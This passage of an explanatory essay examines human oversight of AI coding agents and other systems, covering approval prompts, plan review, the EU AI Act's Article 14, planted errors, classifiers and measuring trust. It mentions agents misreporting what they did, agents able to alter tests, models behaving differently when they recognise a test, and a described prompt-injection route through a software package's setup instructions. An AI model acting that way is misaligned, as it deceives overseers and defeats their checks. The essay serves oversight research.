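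Not all of this reflects trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, automatic approval had contributed, and some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. A developer who turns off prompts for these reasons relies on the agent more but does not necessarily trust it more.

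The 39 percent figure suggests that users of the same product can apply much more scrutiny when they are asked to approve something different. One reason may be that a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of edits give the approver the most information, while most prompts display only a raw command on one line. Reading a plan can also be a better use of time. If a plan takes five times as long to read as a command but determines the next 20 commands, reading the plan takes a quarter as long as reading all 20.

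But people may reject a plan out of preference rather than suspicion. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Suppose the agent plans to repair the billing test by rewriting a date function. The developer may reject the plan because a colleague is replacing that function next week, or because the agent also proposes to switch off two other tests. Only the second rejection involves wariness, but the 39 percent figure includes both. People who ask for a plan may also be more particular than other users.

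The *SWE-chat* logs show a similar pattern. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1 percent of the agent's actions, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. Some of these interruptions may be the same kind of event as the rejected plans in Anthropic's data, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

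Reviewing an agent's plan cannot entirely replace reviewing its commands. If the agent decides to delete a folder halfway through repairing a billing test, the plan will not mention the deletion. A developer who argues over the plan and then approves every command will strongly influence the result but still miss the deletion.

### Whether worried developers check more

Low scrutiny of prompts would matter less if people oversaw agents well in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests are a weak check on an agent that can alter them.

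Wu and colleagues found little evidence that developers compensate for approving agents' actions loosely by using other checks. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve actions less carefully, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

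The survey also measured concern, which is close to distrust. Most developers were very concerned about leaked secrets (68 percent) and unsafe commands (62 percent), but more concerned developers were no more likely to use safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

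Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Some of these developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57 percent of the whole sample said they did, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. But developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of seven types of action, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check more when they see more to fear. The answers are self-reported, and the survey had no questions about trust, so it can't show how distrust affects people who trust an agent equally.

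### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Manual approval might not make sessions safer if people rarely read the prompts. Anthropic compared manual approval with the auto mode classifier, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

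Users or their employers chose the mode, so the comparison was not randomised. They may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where an accident does more damage. Differences in experience or between projects could also have affected the comparison.

Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem, because the safety system may flag the two kinds of session at different rates. In the invented example below, serious harm is equally common in both modes and the system flags every case of it, but it flags many more harmless sessions in auto mode.

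| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged sessions | 800 | 2,100 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The bias could equally run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. The percentages alone don't show which way it runs, because they leave out how many sessions of each kind took place and how many the system flagged.

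It is also unclear how much people reviewed in the manual sessions. Standing permissions let commands run without an approval prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions so that the classifier can check the commands they would have let through. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw. A fairer test would randomly assign sessions to the two modes, grade a random sample from each, and record which harmful commands a person had approved.

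## Designing oversight that combines reliance with wariness

An organisation that wants its staff to use an AI system and still catch its mistakes can try to make them warier, or it can set up procedures that catch mistakes whatever the staff feel. For example, a bank might teach its loan officers to be wary of the AI's recommendations, or it might have a second officer re-examine every twentieth loan. The second officer's check would work even if the first officer trusted the AI completely.

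The evidence on whether changing people's attitudes improves oversight is discouraging. Warnings rarely made people better at telling good advice from bad, and developers who worried more about agents were no more likely to use safeguards. But procedures depend on people too, and a tired second loan officer can approve loans without proper checks as easily as a tired first one. Procedures also cover only the failures that someone planned for, so a wary person may still notice a new one.

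### Institutionalised distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues for relying on procedures. The distrust in the title is mainly of the overseers.

Human overseers may lack the competence or the incentive to oversee an AI system well. Organisations usually introduce a system because it does a task better than their staff, and then expect the staff to spot its mistakes. Some people follow an algorithm's advice too readily, while others avoid it even after seeing that it is more accurate than a person. Overseers may also be bored or short of time, and an outside auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to go easy on the client.

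Laux then separates overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers, such as loan officers, can change a decision before the bank issues it. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, for example, content moderators decide whether a post stays up, and the company's Oversight Board can reverse them. Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have bad incentives.

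The remedy comes from political theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy partly because its rules assume that officials may abuse their power. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight:

- **Justification:** the organisation explains why it needs the system and provides evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors rotate, so that none depends on one client.
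- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, as on a jury.
- **Limited powers:** oversight bodies check one another, and none controls everything.
- **Accountability:** people whom a decision harms can complain or appeal, and perhaps sue.
- **Transparency:** the organisation publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers do in tests.

Some of Laux's six principles conflict. Rotation removes auditors just as they are getting to know a system, and groups can amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence, and intends them mainly for public bodies. The argument rests on an analogy with democracy, and nobody has tested the six principles together on AI.

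Justification seems the most valuable of them. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard a human was in the loop. That extra trust is misplaced if the human catches one dangerous command in seven, as the paid testers of Claude Code did. An organisation that had to publish that figure could hardly present human review as its main safeguard.

Combining reliance with wariness does not require trust and distrust to be separate dimensions, because they can be directed at different things. A customer who distrusts individual bank officers can still trust the bank because its rules are designed to allow for any one officer failing.

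### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under European law, some of the wariness comes from procedures and some from the overseer's own attitude. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in credit scoring and education, so the rule would normally apply to the loan officer's system but not to the developer's coding agent.

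Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output
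- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This extra requirement does not apply where the law treats it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

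Laux, writing about the draft Act, argued that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. But requiring both to accept a match can still reduce the number of false matches accepted. Suppose each checker independently accepts 20 percent of false matches and rejects 10 percent of true ones. Together they will accept only 4 percent of false matches but reject 19 percent of true ones. The benefit shrinks if the same misleading photograph fools both.

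Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

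The same amendment weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Whether the law can require awareness

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. They doubt that the Act's requirement concerning awareness of this bias will be easy to enforce, since awareness is a state of mind.

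Courts infer states of mind from conduct, as when they decide whether someone intended a crime. But one wrongly approved loan is poor evidence of automation bias, because careful people make mistakes too. A pattern of approvals is better evidence. If an officer approved 100 loans in ten minutes, and each file takes two minutes to read, the time stamps prove inattention whatever the officer says about being aware. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine such records.

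A harder problem is that awareness of automation bias may not change behaviour. An officer can define the bias correctly in a training quiz and then approve the next 200 loan applications without reading them. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists. The experiments on disclaimers suggest this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice that doesn't work should not satisfy the law, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

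Providers might instead attach doubts to every output so that nobody could accuse them of encouraging over-reliance. Loan officers would then reject more wrong recommendations, but they would also reject more right ones, which would harm the bank and applicants who deserved a loan.

Responsibility is also divided awkwardly. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bank decides how many files an officer handles in a day. The Act separately requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include tackling automation bias. A lighter workload could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. The law could therefore achieve more by regulating workloads and records than by regulating overseers' awareness of their own bias.

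### Choosing what people review

The simplest way to save an overseer's attention is to ask for it less often. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and asks permission only for the 50 that delete, send or pay for something. If 8 of those 50 are harmful, 16 percent of the permission requests concern a harmful command, compared with 1 percent if the agent asked about every command.

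With the shorter list, two of the ten harmful commands run without anyone seeing them. A developer who caught 13.6 percent of harmful commands when reading all 1,000 prompts would stop between one and two, so the shorter list is better only if the developer catches more than 17 percent of the eight still on it. That seems likely, since the paid testers caught about that share early in a session and a much smaller share after many prompts. But this evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not compare long and short lists. A rule based on the type of command will also miss harm that looks routine, such as an edit to a billing record.

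Reviewing plans is another way to save attention, and users reject plans far more often than commands. But a plan can't cover what the agent decides halfway through the job. An organisation could reduce this problem by requiring the agent to ask again before doing anything outside the approved plan. This would work only with specific plans, because one as vague as "tidy up the project" could permit almost any deletion.

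Explanations can also help people find faults. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people often see explanations as a way to promote trust, but an accurate one may give them a reason for distrust. A recommendation to approve a loan "because the applicant earns £48,000" gives the loan officer a reason to agree. Adding that the figure comes from a 14-month-old payslip also gives the officer something to check. An explanation of a coding agent's work should come from the log of its changes, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

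Telling people where a system tends to fail has helped them spot errors, but highlighting the words a model was less certain about also made them reject good advice. A useful explanation therefore has to point to something the overseer can verify. Verifying it takes time, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may persuade people to accept the answer.

### Planted errors and separate auditors

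People who almost never see a failure get little practice at noticing one. An organisation can provide practice by planting harmless test errors among the real output and telling overseers afterwards whether they caught them. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, changes in reliability kept people alert. Planted errors might have the same effect, though that experiment did not test them.

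Changing only the displayed text of a prompt, as in the study of Claude Code's paid testers, is a safe way to plant an error. However, each tester saw only one planted error, so the study measured the testers without training them.

Even a modest number of planted errors gives a rough measure of oversight. If a team catches 10 of 40, its measured catch rate is 25 percent, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 40 percent. The main drawback is the time staff spend on false problems. Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors, which would raise their score without making them better at catching real ones, so the planted errors need to include subtle failures as well as obvious ones.

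Separating the people who use a system from those who audit it reduces conflicts of interest. An auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the release has less reason to believe that the agent's work is fine than a developer with a deadline tonight.

Adding a second reviewer of the same kind provides only limited extra protection. If two people each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands independently, together they catch about 25 percent. The actual share may be lower, because they are likely to overlook the same things and each may leave the careful reading to the other.

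An auditor who examines sessions afterwards can't prevent a deletion, and usually has time to read only a few sessions. An auditor who reads 5 percent of sessions and spots 80 percent of the problems in them will find only 4 percent of all problems. But if the auditor picks the sessions at random, that sample is enough to estimate how often the developers miss something.

### Automated checkers and limits on access

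An automated checker works without anyone's attention. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that its classifier judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

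A checker also blocks some legitimate work. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

After blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This puts a human reviewer in the sessions where the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. The switch might alert users that something is wrong, but they will miss most of the danger if they treat the new prompts like the old ones.

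Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, responded on 8 August 2026, the day after Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. Willison agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that might still work. A software package could come with instructions to download files before running its tests, and the download tool could steal the user's data. It is hard to see how a classifier would tell this from an ordinary installation.

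That test has other limitations. The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and a system that passes all 72 could still fail on up to about 4 percent of similar ones. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas an attacker could tune them against the current one. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

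Willison would prefer to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent that works on a copy of the billing system with dummy customers can't leak a real address, however badly the checker and the developer perform. Restricting access in this way is the most dependable form of wariness because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But it rules out some useful jobs, such as finding a fault that appears only in the live system.

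People may worry less about an AI because something is checking it, as they already do when the checker is human. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

Relaxing does more harm when the reviewer was careful before. The paid testers caught so little that leaving everything to the classifier would have made almost no difference. But suppose a careful engineer catches 80 percent of dangerous commands on a live system, and the classifier independently catches 89 percent. Together they miss 2.2 percent. If the engineer relaxes and catches only 13.6 percent, together they miss 9.5 percent, more than four times as many. An organisation should therefore worry most about complacency among its best reviewers, who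 probably have the most dangerous work.

People may also give the agent riskier jobs because they feel protected. But the testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11 percent, so for the typical user, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit.

### Whether controls erode trust

Management researchers object to building distrust into procedures because controls can damage the trust they are meant to support. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) in which binding contracts produced good cooperation but significantly reduced trust, while non-binding contracts produced less cooperation but did not significantly reduce trust. Guo and colleagues also list monitoring and surveillance among the conditions that earlier studies have linked to distrust.

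Controls could have this effect in at least two ways. People who notice that someone is watching them may feel insulted and cooperate less. Controls also make good behaviour harder to interpret, because a supplier who delivers on time under threat of a penalty may be reliable or may only fear the penalty.

Resentment is much less of a concern when people supervise a machine. We have no evidence that a coding agent works worse because a developer reads its commands. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so monitoring may still change a machine's behaviour.

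The problem of interpretation applies fully to machines. If a checker blocks every attempt to delete the database, the database stays intact whether the agent is safe or not, and a developer who looks only at results will credit the agent for what the checker did. The developer can solve this by having the checker log each attempt it blocks, which is rarely possible with people. A month without damage is better evidence that the agent is safe if the checker blocked no attempts than if it blocked 30.

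The objection is strongest when the overseer is the one being supervised. Employees may resent controls such as planted errors, time stamps and audits. An officer who fears a bad score might reject good loans to look vigilant, or hide a mistake the bank needs to know about. The bank can reduce this risk by explaining the tests in advance and using the results to change workloads and tools before it blames anyone. Applying the controls to everyone would also help, since an officer who is singled out has more reason to feel insulted.

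### People affected by the system

All these measures help an organisation make an AI system do what the organisation wants. Paaßen and colleagues are concerned with people whose aims may differ from the organisation's. They define healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards certain ways of using AI, which is broader than the critical attitude to outputs that Peters and Visser recommend.

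In their example, a health insurance customer's premium depends on an AI's risk score. The customer gains nothing from a checker that makes the AI follow the insurer's instructions more faithfully. They suggest that the customer has reason for distrust because the insurer wants to profit, the system is opaque, and perhaps a machine should never make such a decision. They think this distrust can be justified even if the insurer does not overcharge.

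This seems right when the customer has no way to find out. But different evidence bears on each reason. If independent researchers compared the scores with customers' later illnesses and found no exaggeration, the worry about profit would weaken. The objection that a machine should not decide would remain, however much the system improved.

Laux's principle of accountability suits this kind of objection because it lets affected people challenge a decision for reasons the designers did not consider. Paaßen and colleagues go further and say that healthy distrust may lead people to question whether a task should be automated at all. An insurer that took this seriously would ask customers whether to automate the task before it bought the system. The paper by Paaßen and colleagues is conceptual and does not test how to encourage healthy distrust or tell it from the unhealthy kind.

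### Measuring both attitudes and both kinds of error

An organisation can find out which of these measures work for its own staff by surveying them. It should measure trust and distrust separately, using several statements for each, all about one system doing one job. Both sets should mix favourable and unfavourable wording. It should also ask how much damage a mistake could do, so that it can tell distrust from concern about the stakes.

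Employees may be reluctant to admit that they distrust an AI system, especially one their manager chose. Guo and colleagues note that surveys can underestimate distrust because people consider it undesirable, and they recommend anonymity and careful wording. Full anonymity would prevent the organisation from linking employees' attitudes to their performance, so an outside researcher could give each employee a random code and keep the list of names.

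Overrides, the cases in which a person rejects the system's output, are one measure of behaviour, and the law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse them. Overrides alone can't show how many errors people accepted or whether the rejections were right. To find out, an organisation also needs to plant errors and have experts review a random sample of accepted and rejected output.

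Experts will sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate is below 80 percent of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The employer may still consider the result fair, and one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who rejects this shortlist is correct by the provider's standard but mistaken by the employer's, so the organisation has to choose a standard before it counts correct and mistaken rejections.

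Suppose a bank randomly assigns its loan officers to four groups and gets the following invented results.

| Group | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 2.0 | 31% | 7% |
| Memo urging caution | 4.0 | 3.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Quiz on automation bias | 5.0 | 3.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Examples of the AI's past failures | 5.0 | 3.5 | 69% | 7% |

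With all four measures, the bank can see that the memo made officers reject more of everything, the quiz changed their attitude but not their work, and the examples roughly doubled their sensitivity. Measuring only distrust would have made all three seem equally effective, and counting only the errors caught would have hidden the difference between the memo and the examples.

The bank still wouldn't know whether the examples worked by making officers more distrustful or by teaching them what to look for. It could test this by giving a fifth group a checklist with items such as "confirm the date of the payslip" and no mention of past failures. If those officers also rejected 69 percent of the wrong recommendations and 7 percent of the right ones, while their distrust stayed at 2.0, the bank could improve its oversight without making anyone more distrustful.
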